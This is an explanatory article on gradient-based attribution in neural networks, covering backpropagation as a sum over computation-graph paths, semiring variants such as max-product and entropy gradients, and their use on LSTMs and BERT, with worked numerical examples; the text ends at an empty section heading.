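# Gradients as explanations of neural networks

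## What is attribution, and what is a gradient?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another using a large set of constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. There are usually far too many of them for anyone to read them and see why the network produced a particular output. One response is attribution, which gives each part of the input, or each part of the network's interior, a score for how much it mattered to that output. Many attribution methods compute these scores from the gradient, which is a vector of derivatives.

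### A network as a function from numbers to scores

Image classifiers are the simplest case to picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, studied one that they had trained on 1.2 million labelled images from 1,000 classes. Its input is the list of pixel values in an image and its output is a list of 1,000 numbers, one per class. In between, such a network alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the general form as

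$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1 x + b^1)\dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

where each $W$ is a matrix of weights, each $b$ is a vector of added constants (biases), and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without $\phi$ the whole stack would collapse into a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

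The raw scores at the end are logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and each probability depends on all three logits. If the second and third logits fall to 0 and −1, the first class's probability rises to 0.84 although its own logit is unchanged. Simonyan and colleagues used logits when searching for images that maximise the score of a class, because a search on the probability could succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability and found the resulting images less clear.

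A derivative relates a change in one number to a change in another, so before differentiating a 1,000-class network, we have to choose one of its outputs or combine several into a single number, called the metric. The metric might be a logit, a probability, the logarithm of a probability, or the difference between two logits. Because the softmax denominator cancels, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, $S_a - S_b = \log(P_a/P_b)$, so a difference of 1 makes the first class about 2.7 times as probable as the second. In the deep-learning library PyTorch, the function *torch.autograd.backward* requires a vector of weights when the output is a list of numbers, and in effect differentiates the weighted sum.

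The choice of metric can change the explanation a great deal. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) examines why GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". When gradient-based methods explained the score of "barking" alone, they usually gave most of the credit to "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb in "-ing", but it would do the same for "crying" or "walking". When the methods explained the score of "barking" minus the score of "crying", "dog" stood out, and with "walking" as the alternative, "stop" did. Asking why the model predicted "barking" is therefore vague until someone names the alternative. The paper also tests the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, where a rule identifies the word that determines which sentence is correct. Explanations of the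 difference between two scores matched those words better than explanations of a single score, which did not always beat random numbers. However, the rules identify what a linguist would expect a model to rely on, so the test cannot show what the models actually relied on.

### Scores for inputs and scores for components

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, define attribution as a function that takes one output of a model and assigns a score to each of a chosen set of things. What changes from one branch of the field to another is the set. In feature attribution it is the input's features, such as pixels or words. In component attribution it is the parts inside the network, which can be as small as a single neuron or as large as a layer. (There is also data attribution, which scores the training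 examples.)

For the sentence about the dog, a feature attribution is a list of six scores, one for each word. It could give "dog" the highest score without showing where in the network the word had its effect. A component attribution for the same prediction scores the network's parts instead, and it could single out one part without showing which word that part was responding to. Both kinds of attribution may use the same mathematics. Many people who study network interiors use "feature" to mean a human-interpretable property that the internal numbers encode, but in feature attribution it means a coordinate of the input, or a token when several coordinates belong together.

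The definition does not specify what the scores should be. Wang and colleagues point out that a prediction is one number while the scores are many, so infinitely many lists of scores could accompany the same prediction. They also note that importance has no rigorous mathematical definition that could be used to choose among these lists. Each method therefore needs its own notion of importance.

### The parts of a transformer

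Most current language models are transformers. The account below covers only those that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It largely follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A token is a discrete symbol, so researchers can't differentiate with respect to it. They differentiate with respect to the numbers in its embedding instead, and must then combine the derivatives into one score per token, for instance by taking the length of the vector they form.

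Each position in the text then has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the update as a single sum. For one position, and a layer with $H$ attention heads, it comes to

$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_H) + m$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream before and after the layer, $a_1$ to $a_H$ are the outputs of the heads, and $m$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron). All of these intermediate numbers are activations.

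Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the residual vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, using a dot product divided by a fixed constant, and a softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values with those weights, and a fourth matrix converts the average into a vector that is added to the residual stream. Suppose there are two positions and the comparisons give 2 and 0. The weights are then about 0.88 and 0.12, so the average is 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second. An earlier token can affect the head's output through its value, which is included in the average, and through its key, which helps determine how much weight that value gets.

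The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width. The outputs of the non-linear function are the neurons.

Modern models normalise the vector before each attention or MLP block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The first two steps turn both (1, 3) and (10, 30) into (−1, 1), so the block receives the pattern of the entries without their overall size. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

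The model normalises the last residual vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits for the next token. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit, ignoring the final normalisation, as a sum of direct contributions from each head, each MLP and the embedding. These contributions leave out any effect a head has by changing the input of a later layer.

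### From derivative to Jacobian

The derivative of a function of one variable is the limit of a ratio, the change in the output over the change in the input, as the input change shrinks to nothing:

$$f'(w) = \lim_{\delta \to 0}\frac{f(w+\delta)-f(w)}{\delta}$$

For $f(w) = w^2$ at $w = 3$, the derivative is 6. Increasing $w$ by 0.01 raises the output from 9 to 9.0601, which is 6.01 times the step, and smaller steps bring this ratio closer to 6. For ReLU, the ratio has no single limit at zero, where the slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so a program must choose a value there. Simonyan and colleagues use 0.

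A function of several variables has a partial derivative with respect to each one. To calculate it, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats all the other variables as constants. For example, take $f(a,b) = a^2 b$ at the point $a = 3$, $b = 2$. The partial derivative with respect to $a$ is $2ab = 12$, and with respect to $b$ it is $a^2 = 9$.

The gradient is the vector of all the partial derivatives, here (12, 9). Its entries refer to moving one variable at a time, but for a differentiable function they also determine what happens when several move together. The directional derivative gives the rate of change along any chosen direction $v$, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that it equals the inner product of the gradient with $v$:

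$$\partial f(w)[v] = \sum_i v_i\,\partial_i f(w) = \langle v, \nabla f(w)\rangle$$

Along (1, 1), where both variables grow at the same rate, the directional derivative is 12 + 9 = 21. Increasing each variable by 0.01 raises the output from 18 to about 18.211, close to the predicted increase of 0.21. Among directions of length 1, the output rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, (0.8, 0.6), at a rate of 15.

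If a function has several outputs, each output has its own gradient, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are those gradients. If we add a second output, $g(a,b) = a + b$, to the example, the Jacobian at (3, 2) has the rows (12, 9) and (1, 1). A classifier with 1,000 logits has a Jacobian with 1,000 rows. If the metric is one logit, its gradient is that logit's row. If the metric is the difference between two logits, its gradient is the difference between their rows. In the example, the gradient of $f - g$ is (11, 8).

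### A model that its gradient describes completely

Consider the linear model

$$f(a,b) = 3a - 2b + 1$$

The model $3a - 2b + 1$ has the gradient (3, −2) at all values of $a$ and $b$. At $a = 2$, $b = 1$ its output is 5. We can use the gradient to calculate the output at $a = 7$, $b = 4$ without running the model again. The first input rises by 5 and the second by 3, so the output changes by 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9, from 5 to 14. This method is exact for any change in the inputs. The gradient and the constant 1, which shifts every output by the same amount, fully describe the model's behavior.

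Simonyan and colleagues also start with a class score that is a weighted sum of pixel values, and argue that the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of pixel values, so they approximate it near a given image with the linear function that has the same value and gradient there. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) also describes the gradient as the best linear approximation at a point.

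A deep network's gradient can differ from one input to another, and a single ReLU is enough to cause this. Passing the linear model's output through a ReLU gives $\max(0,\, 3a - 2b + 1)$. At (2, 1) the gradient is still (3, −2). At (0, 2) the sum inside is −3, so the output and both entries of the gradient are 0. A large network contains many ReLUs, and changing the input can switch some of them on or off. A gradient computed at one photograph therefore describes the network at that photograph, and may be a poor guide to the network at another.

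### Gradients for explaining and gradients for training

To train a network, we take gradients with respect to the weights and hold the data fixed, but to explain an output, we usually take them with respect to the inputs and hold the weights fixed. For the linear model $f = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, with weights (3, −2), constant 1 and input (2, 1), the gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, −2), which is the weights. The gradient with respect to the weights is (2, 1), which is the input.

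Training also uses a gradient, but of the loss, a scalar that measures error. Suppose the right answer for this input was 4 and the loss is the squared error, $(5-4)^2 = 1$. Its gradient with respect to the two weights is (4, 2), and its derivative with respect to the constant is 2. Gradient descent moves each of them a small step against its derivative. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 2.6 and −2.2 and the constant becomes 0.8, so the output falls to 3.8 and the loss to 0.04. Training therefore changes the model, while an explanatory gradient describes how the output of the unchanged model would respond to a different input.

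The same goes for activations. To get the derivative of a logit with respect to a head's output, we treat that output as a variable we can set directly, hold the weights fixed, and ask how the logit would respond. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives, whichever variables we choose.

Data attribution is an exception to this division, because it often uses weight gradients to explain an output. Zhang and colleagues describe a simple version, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for a training example and for a test example, then takes the inner product of the two gradients. A large positive value means that a training step on the first example would also have reduced the loss on the second.

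## What does backpropagation add up, and what does the total hide?

Changing one input of a network usually affects the output through several routes. In a transformer, a token's embedding can reach the next-token logits through the keys and values of many attention heads, with the residual stream linking one layer to the next. Backpropagation multiplies the local derivatives along each route and adds up the results. The total is the ordinary gradient, which Du and colleagues call the (+, ×) gradient because it is a sum of products. A total of zero can mean that no route has any effect, or that routes with opposite effects cancel out.

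### Bauer's formula

We need the network's computation graph to list the routes. Each elementary operation is a node, with an arrow coming in from each of its arguments. An arrow's weight is the local derivative, the partial derivative of the operation's result with respect to that argument. For a product $s \cdot t$, the local derivative with respect to $s$ is $t$, so the arrow weights depend on the network's input.

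Friedrich Bauer published the formula for combining these weights in 1974, in a paper on rounding error. As Du and colleagues explain it, each path has a weight, and the derivative of the output $F$ with respect to any earlier node $s$ is the sum of the weights of the paths between them:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s} = \sum_{p} g(p), \qquad g(p) = \ell_1\,\ell_2 \cdots \ell_K$$

Backpropagation adds up the weights $g(p)$ of all directed paths $p$ from $s$ to $F$. Each path's weight is the product of the local derivatives $\ell_1$ to $\ell_K$ on its arrows.

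Their paper illustrates the graph with the function

$$f(x,y) = e^x + (x-y)\cdot y$$

At $x = 2$, $y = 1$, a program would compute $u = e^x \approx 7.389$, then $d = x - y = 1$, then $q = d \cdot y = 1$, and finally $f = u + q \approx 8.389$.

The variable $y$ enters this calculation twice, so two paths lead from it to the output. The path through $d$ has local derivatives −1 (raising $y$ lowers $d$), 1 (the current value of $y$, which is the derivative of $q$ with respect to $d$), and 1, so its weight is −1. The path straight from $y$ to $q$ has local derivatives 1 (the current value of $d$) and 1, so its weight is 1. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $y$ is −1 + 1 = 0.

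Yet $y$ matters to this function. Raising it from 1 to 2 makes $d$ zero, and $f$ falls by 1. Lowering it from 1 to 0 makes $f$ fall by 1 as well. With $x$ at 2, changing $y$ from 1 to $1 + \delta$ changes $f$ by exactly $-\delta^2$. A step of 0.01 therefore changes the output by only 0.0001, and the derivative of zero is correct as a statement about very small steps. Someone who read it as "$y$ has no influence here" would be wrong. (Cancellation between paths also occurs in language models, where it is one source of error in gradient-based estimates of what an intervention will do.)

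The variable $x$ also has two paths. The one through $u$ has weight $e^2 \approx 7.389$ and the one through $d$ and $q$ has weight 1, so the total is about 8.389.

### One backward pass instead of a list of paths

Backpropagation computes these totals without listing any paths. It keeps a running total for every node, starting at 1 for the output and 0 everywhere else, and works through the nodes from last to first. For each arrow into a node, it multiplies the node's total by the arrow's local derivative and adds the result to the total of the node where the arrow starts.

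In the example, the pass begins at $f$, and $u$ and $q$ each receive 1. At $q$, the pass multiplies by the two local derivatives, so $d$ and $y$ each receive 1. At $d$, $x$ receives 1 and $y$ receives −1, which brings the total for $y$ to 0. At $u$, $x$ receives 7.389, which brings its total to 8.389. The pass does one multiplication and one addition for each of the seven arrows in the graph. The local derivatives at $q$ depend on the values of $d$ and $y$, so the program has to keep the values from the forward pass.

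Backpropagation saves no work in the example with four paths and seven arrows, but it does when many paths share a section. Suppose two arrows with weights 2 and 3 lead from a variable into a node, and two more with weights 5 and 7 lead from that node to the output. (Strictly, each pair would need intermediate nodes, but their remaining local derivatives can all be 1.) Multiplying the weights along each of the four paths and adding the products gives 10 + 14 + 15 + 21 = 60. Backpropagation first computes 5 + 7 = 12 at the shared node, then 2 × 12 + 3 × 12 = 60. The answers agree because multiplication distributes over addition, so backpropagation can add up what lies beyond the shared node once and use the sum for every path that arrives there.

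A layered network can have far more paths than arrows. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) considers a graph with one input, three successive layers of $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ nodes, and one output. Bauer's sum has $d_1 d_2 d_3$ terms, each a product of four local derivatives. With 1,000 nodes per layer, the graph has a billion paths but only about two million arrows. Another 1,000-node layer would multiply the number of paths by 1,000 and add only a million arrows. The computation needed for backpropagation grows with the number of arrows, while the number of paths usually grows exponentially with depth. Backpropagation solves each shared subproblem once and stores the answer, a method computer scientists call dynamic programming.

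The same trick works from the input end. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a review, gives a recursion for this. If $D(n)$ is the derivative of node $n$ with respect to one chosen input, then

$$D(n) = \sum_{m} \ell(m,n)\, D(m)$$

where the sum runs over the nodes $m$ with an arrow into $n$, and $\ell(m,n)$ is the local derivative on that arrow. A program can evaluate this while it computes the function itself. However, one such run gives the derivatives of every node with respect to one input, so a network with thousands of inputs would need thousands of runs. A backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every node, and attribution needs exactly that.

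*Randomized Automatic Differentiation* (2020) estimates Bauer's sum by sampling paths at random from the graph. A small sample can mislead, as the example above shows. If we pick one of the two paths from $y$ and double its weight to allow for the one we skipped, we get −2 or 2. These estimates average to the right answer, 0, but neither equals it.

### Replacing addition with another operation

Backpropagation would work just as well with other operations in place of addition and multiplication, provided they obey a few rules. A set of values with two such operations is a semiring. One operation, written $\oplus$, combines alternatives. It has to be associative and commutative, so that neither grouping nor order matters. The other, $\otimes$, combines successive steps and has to be associative. Each has an identity element, $\bar 0$ for $\oplus$ and $\bar 1$ for $\otimes$, that leaves other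 values unchanged. The rule that makes the shortcut valid is distributivity:

$$a \otimes (b \oplus c) = (a \otimes b) \oplus (a \otimes c)$$

Du and colleagues also require that $\bar 0 \otimes k = \bar 0$ for every $k$, so that a path with a missing link contributes nothing. The operation $\oplus$ does not have to be reversible the way addition is, so operations such as "take the larger" can qualify.

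Semirings are much older than deep learning. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) lists uses in parsing, probabilistic inference, databases and the analysis of networks and programs. It describes their benefit as separating the compact encoding of a set of paths from the choice of how to score and combine them. For example, if $\otimes$ is addition and $\oplus$ is the minimum, the algorithm adds up the distances along each route through a network and keeps the smallest total, which is the length of the shortest route.

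Du and colleagues apply this to the graph of local derivatives. Their semiring backpropagation starts the output at $\bar 1$ and every other node at $\bar 0$, then runs the usual backward pass with $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ in place of + and ×. It leaves the local derivatives unchanged, whereas several other methods change the derivatives and keep the operations. They replace the operations because the gradient is a sum over all paths, and nobody can tell from the sum whether a few paths account for most of it.

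### The strongest path

If $\oplus$ is the maximum and $\otimes$ is ordinary multiplication, the backward pass gives the highest weight of any path. For $y$ in the worked example, this is max(−1, 1) = 1, from the path that goes straight to $q$. For $x$ it is 7.389, from the path through $u$. If the pass also stores which option gave the maximum at each node, we can recover the path.

An unmodified backward pass can give the wrong answer when derivatives are negative, because multiplication by a negative number does not distribute over the maximum. Suppose a variable feeds a node with a local derivative of −1, and paths of weight 2 and 3 lead from that node to the output. The variable's paths have weights −2 and −3, so the maximum is −2, but a pass that kept only the 3 at the node would arrive at −3. The maximum and multiplication therefore form a semiring on the non-negative numbers but not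 on all the real numbers, although Du and colleagues present them as a semiring on all the real numbers in their main text.

The implementation in the paper's appendix avoids this error. For each node, it stores the highest and lowest path weights from there to the output, with a pointer for each. When it crosses an arrow with a negative local derivative, it swaps their roles. In the last example, it would store 3 and 2 at the node, multiply the 2 by −1 and correctly get −2 as the maximum. The extra work per arrow is fixed, so the running time still grows in proportion to the number of arrows.

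The paper also mentions using the absolute values of the local derivatives. Multiplication does then distribute over the maximum, but the result no longer distinguishes a path that raises the output from one that lowers it. The two paths from $y$ would tie at 1.

### How widely the weight is spread

The strongest path may stand far above the rest or barely ahead of a million others. To measure this, Du and colleagues use entropy. They take the absolute value $|g(p)|$ of each path's weight, divide by the sum $Z$ of all the absolute values so that the shares add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the shares:

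$$-\sum_p \frac{|g(p)|}{Z}\log\frac{|g(p)|}{Z} \;=\; \log Z - \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p |g(p)|\log|g(p)|$$

The entropy is 0 when one path has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum of $\log n$ when all $n$ paths have equal weight.

The right-hand side needs two sums over all paths, and the expectation semiring computes both in one pass. Its values are pairs of numbers, with the operations

$$\langle a,b\rangle \oplus \langle c,d\rangle = \langle a+c,\; b+d\rangle, \qquad \langle a,b\rangle \otimes \langle c,d\rangle = \langle ac,\; ad+bc\rangle$$

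Each local derivative $w$ becomes the pair $\langle |w|,\, |w|\log|w|\rangle$. When we multiply two of these pairs, the second entry of the product is $|w_1||w_2|\log|w_2| + |w_1||w_2|\log|w_1|$, which equals $|w_1w_2|\log|w_1w_2|$. The pair for a whole path therefore contains its absolute weight and that weight times its logarithm. Adding the pairs over all paths gives the two sums.

In the example, every arrow on the paths from $y$ has a local derivative of 1 or −1, so each arrow becomes $\langle 1, 0\rangle$. Each path then has the value $\langle 1,0\rangle$, and the two paths sum to $\langle 2,0\rangle$. The entropy is $\ln 2 - 0/2 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two paths. For $x$, the path through $u$ has 88% of the weight, so the entropy is lower, at about 0.37.

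The maximum and the entropy don't show that the paths from $y$ cancel. Two paths with weights 1 and 1 would also have a maximum of 1 and an entropy of $\ln 2$, but their gradient would be 2. Comparing the gradient with $Z$, which is already calculated for the entropy, does show the cancellation. If no paths cancel, $Z$ equals the absolute value of the gradient. For $y$, $Z$ is 2 and the gradient is 0, so the paths cancel completely. For a variable that has no effect along any path, both are 0.

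### Path weights depend on how the function is written

All these path quantities have a weakness that the gradient does not. The gradient depends only on the function, so any two programs that compute the same function have the same gradient wherever it exists. The paths belong to the program. The term $(x-y)\cdot y$ is equal to $x\cdot y - y^2$, and a program could just as well compute it that way. If squaring is a single step with derivative $2y$, the path through $x \cdot y$ has weight 2 and the path through $y^2$ has weight −2. Their sum is still 0, but the maximum has doubled. Here are four ways to write the same term, all evaluated at $x = 2$, $y = 1$:

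| Form of the term | Path weights from $y$ | Sum | Maximum | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x-y)\cdot y$ | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| $x\cdot y - y^2$, squaring in one step | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| $x\cdot y - y\cdot y$ | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1.04 |
| $x^2/4 - (y - x/2)^2$, squaring in one step | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The form in the last row has a single path from $y$, which passes through a square whose derivative is 0 because $y - x/2$ is 0. The gradient is therefore 0 without any cancellation, so whether paths cancel depends on the computation graph. The gradient is a bad guide to raising $y$ from 1 to 2 because the function curves. Cancellation can't be the cause, since the gradient is equally bad when there is only one path. The maximum also depends on the graph, since adding $100y - 100y$ to the program would raise it to at least 100 without changing any output.

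A trained network's architecture does not fully determine its path weights, though it would be reasonable to prefer its paths to those of an arbitrary rewriting, since someone designed its graph and researchers can alter the parts one at a time. Take the dot product of a query and a key. Suppose the query is (3, 4), and raising one coordinate of the residual vector changes the key at the rate (3, 4). Ignoring the constant that scales the dot product, the paths through the key's two coordinates have weights 9 and 16, for a total of 25. We can change the head's weight matrices so that all its queries and keys rotate together, which leaves every dot product, and therefore the network's function, unchanged. If the rotation takes (3, 4) to (5, 0), the path weights become 25 and 0, so the largest weight rises from 16 to 25 while the total stays the same.

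The paths through all the coordinates of the key add up to 25 either way. A graph with one node per vector is therefore less affected by this kind of rewriting than a graph with one node per number, but each of its arrows stands for a sum in which weights may already have cancelled. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), who decomposed gradients into paths before semiring backpropagation existed, note in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* that the level of detail changes the paths and the scale of their contributions, but not what the model computes.

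### Listing the paths in a small network

The network in that study was a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and uses gates to control what it keeps in memory. Lu and colleagues studied how it makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the boys behind the tree run". Their metric was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. They constructed a number-neutral version of the subject's embedding, halfway between its singular and plural forms, and averaged the path weights over the inputs between the neutral version and the real one. Bauer's formula still holds after averaging, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

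They then listed every path at the level of gates. There were 16 when the verb came straight after the subject, 6,946 when a phrase like "behind the tree" stood in between, and 41,561 when the sentence also had an adverb. The same path made the largest positive contribution in all of these structures. It goes from the subject into the first layer's memory, then up into the second layer's memory, where it stays until the verb. For singular subjects, its share of the positive total fell from 47% with 16 paths to 10% with 6,946 and 7% with 41,561. For plural subjects, it fell from 33% to 5% and then 3%. Even 3% is large for one path in 41,561, but the other paths supply the remaining 97% of the positive total.

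An intervening noun such as "tree" used the same kind of route and contributed negatively if its number differed from the subject's. To test whether these routes mattered, Lu and colleagues fixed some gates at their average values and measured how often the model still preferred the right verb. On the sentences with a prepositional phrase, the intact model was right 87% of the time. Fixing the gates on the subject's main route reduced this to 51%, about chance, and fixing those on the intervening noun's route raised it to 93%. When only the subject's main route could vary, accuracy was 70%.

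This is better evidence than path weights alone because it comes from changing the model. But fixing a gate blocks every path through it, not only the one under study. The fall to 51% therefore shows that the model needed those gates when processing the subject, but not that a single path with 5% or 10% of the positive total was mainly responsible.

### Searching for paths in BERT

The number of paths in the LSTM grows exponentially with the distance between subject and verb, and in a transformer the count is hopeless from the start. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in a masked word using the words on both sides of it. For sentences of a little over ten words, a graph with nodes for attention heads and skip connections has at least $10^{11}$ paths. (A skip connection copies a position's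 vector past the attention heads, as the residual stream does.)

One method searches for a good path one layer at a time. It starts with all the paths from a word to the output, keeps the first-layer node whose paths have the largest total, and moves on to the next layer. The chain rule gives each total as a product of derivatives between the chosen nodes, so the computer doesn't have to list the individual paths.

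Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss the best path. Suppose one node has paths of weight 10 and −10 through it, and another has a single path of weight 1. The totals are 0 and 1, so the search goes to the second node and never finds the path of weight 10. Any method that uses totals to decide where to look can miss paths in this way.

Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the paths that the search found, which suggests that a word's influence often stays at its own position for several layers before attention moves it. Lu and colleagues also tested the model on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, keeping only the selected nodes and setting the rest to zero. Accuracy was between 96% and 100% when they kept whole vectors at the selected positions. It was between 56% and 70% when they kept only one attention head or skip connection at each step, compared with 50%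 for random selections of nodes. Setting most of a network to zero is a drastic intervention, which may account for part of the lost accuracy.

### What semiring gradients found

Semiring backpropagation finds the strongest path exactly, without a search, in time proportional to the number of arrows. Du and colleagues first tried it on a network whose method they thought they could predict, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. They trained it on 10,000 sequences of ten numbers to say whether the first number appears again later, and it reached 100% accuracy on validation data. The obvious way to solve this task with attention is to compare the first token's query with the keys of the other tokens. If the network does this, the strongest paths should run through that query and those keys, above all the key of the repeated token.

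They found this pattern, with the highest values at the repeated token's keys. They call the result strong evidence that the max-product gradient reflects the importance of components. The result fits that claim, but the experiment compares the paths with how the researchers expected the model to work. They did not disable the queries or keys to confirm that this model depended on them.

The next test used a 6-layer BERT on 670 sentences with at least one attractor, a noun that comes before the verb and differs in number from the subject. In "all the other albums produced by this band [MASK] their own article", the subject is "albums" and the attractor is "band". The metric was the log-probability of the correct verb form ("have") minus that of the incorrect one ("has"). In the earlier layers, the strongest paths from the subject ran mostly through the skip connections, which matched the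 result of the greedy search. In the last layer, they ran entirely through attention, and 76% of the subject's gradient there passed through the keys.

The switch to attention in the last layer is unsurprising, because BERT reads its prediction from the masked position. A path that is still at the subject's position when it enters that layer can reach the masked position only through attention, by way of the subject position's key or value. The experiment adds the split between keys, which help set the attention weights, and values. Du and colleagues speculate that agreement depends on weighting the subject and the attractors properly. The attractors' strongest paths also went mainly through keys, with smaller weights. Since these paths run through single numbers, the 76% figure could change if someone rewrote the heads' weight matrices without changing the function they compute.

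The entropy gradient did worse. Du and colleagues expected that a model trained on a harder task would use more of its paths and so have higher entropy. They trained 2-layer transformers on artificial tasks, such as checking whether a sequence contains every member of a given set, or sorting sequences into classes by how many 1s they contain. They measured difficulty by minimum description length, roughly the total loss a model accumulates as it learns the task from more and more data. They left out models that did not reach 90% accuracy.

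The results contradicted the prediction. As difficulty rose, entropy seemed to fall among tasks with two possible answers, and to fall and then rise again among the counting tasks. The paper speculates that models concentrate on fewer paths as a task gets harder, then need more of the network once it is hard enough. In a further test on 1,000 agreement sentences with one to four attractors each, entropy had almost no correlation with the number of attractors once sentence length was held roughly constant.

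Entropy rose with sentence length in BERT and with the width of a small network, as Du and colleagues expected. Both changes add paths, which raises the maximum possible entropy, so it is risky to compare the entropies of graphs of different sizes. Even for graphs of the same size, nobody has yet shown what a high entropy means for the model's behaviour.

### Cost and later use

Semiring backpropagation in theory takes time proportional to the number of arrows, as ordinary backpropagation does, but Du and colleagues' implementation was slow. The method needs access to the whole computation graph, so they wrote their own differentiation library, prioritizing readability and easy extension over speed. Computing the ordinary, max-product and entropy gradients for a single sentence could take several minutes on the 6-layer BERT, a small model even in 2023. They urged the developers of the main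 deep-learning frameworks to add support for semirings.

There is little sign that semiring backpropagation was later used in interpretability, and the clearest later use is in a different field. Maene and De Raedt (2025), in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*, cite the method and adapt it to systems that combine neural networks with logical formulas. Their generalised gradient gives the value of a formula after fixing one of its variables as true or false, in whichever semiring the user chooses. They aim to train such systems faster, and on their logical problems they report beating the PyTorch and JAX libraries by several orders of magnitude. The values in their version of the max-product semiring are never negative, so the sign problem does not arise. The speedup is encouraging, but it comes from an implementation for logical circuits and does not carry over directly to a transformer.

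## Why did the gradient become a common tool for explanation?

The ordinary gradient has none of the practical obstacles that held back semiring backpropagation. Anyone who trains a network already has fast software for computing it, and one backward pass gives a score for every input. This convenience is a good reason to try gradients first, but it doesn't show that the scores measure importance. Evidence of that had to come from experiments, and the early evidence was much weaker than the case for convenience.

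### What a gradient costs

In 1982, the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe said that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes only 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone. People might naturally guess that the gradient of a function of $n$ variables takes about $n$ times as much work as the function, but Wolfe called a version of this guess a common misconception (quoted in Griewank, 2012, *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*).

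A year later, in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, Baur and Strassen (1983) proved that computing a rational function together with all its partial derivatives takes at most four times as many operations as computing the function alone, however many variables it has. Rational functions use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If we count only multiplications and divisions, excluding multiplication by constants, the factor is three. They mainly used the theorem to show that some functions are hard to compute. If the partial derivatives together need many multiplications, the function must need at least a third as many.

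Networks also use exponentials and square roots, which are not rational functions. Griewank (2014), in *On Automatic Differentiation and Algorithmic Linearization*, gives an argument that covers them, by comparing the two passes one operation at a time. A multiplication $v = s \cdot t$ takes one operation in the forward pass. If $\bar v$ is the running total at $v$, the backward pass does this:

$$\bar s \leftarrow \bar s + \bar v\, t, \qquad \bar t \leftarrow \bar t + \bar v\, s$$

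That is two multiplications and two additions, so the two passes together take five operations where the function alone took one. Multiplication is roughly the worst case among the usual operations, so the two passes over the whole program take at most about as much computation as five evaluations of the function, regardless of the number of inputs.

Explaining a network should usually cost less than this limit. The weights are fixed, so in a product of a weight and an activation, only the activation needs a derivative. The backward pass then does one multiplication and one addition for each weight, as the forward pass did, and the gradient costs about one extra forward pass. (Attention also multiplies activations by each other, which costs more.)

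Estimates vary of how much computation a gradient takes in practice, relative to evaluating the function alone. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, cites the textbook by Griewank and Andrea Walther for an upper bound of 6 times as much and typical values of 2 to 3. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) gives a typical range of 5 to 10 for running time, but says it depends heavily on the program. Operation counts leave out the time spent storing and retrieving values from the forward pass. In the worst case, the memory for these values grows in proportion to the number of operations, although a program can save memory by recomputing some of the values.

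Backpropagation is also efficient for only one output at a time. Griewank shows this with a function that computes one weighted sum of $n$ inputs, takes its sine and multiplies the result by $m$ different constants. With 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the function needs about 151,500 multiplications, but its Jacobian has about 150 million entries, which usually all differ. Explaining one logit, or the difference between two, takes one backward pass, but explaining all 1,000 logits separately takes 1,000.

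### The same scores by changing the input

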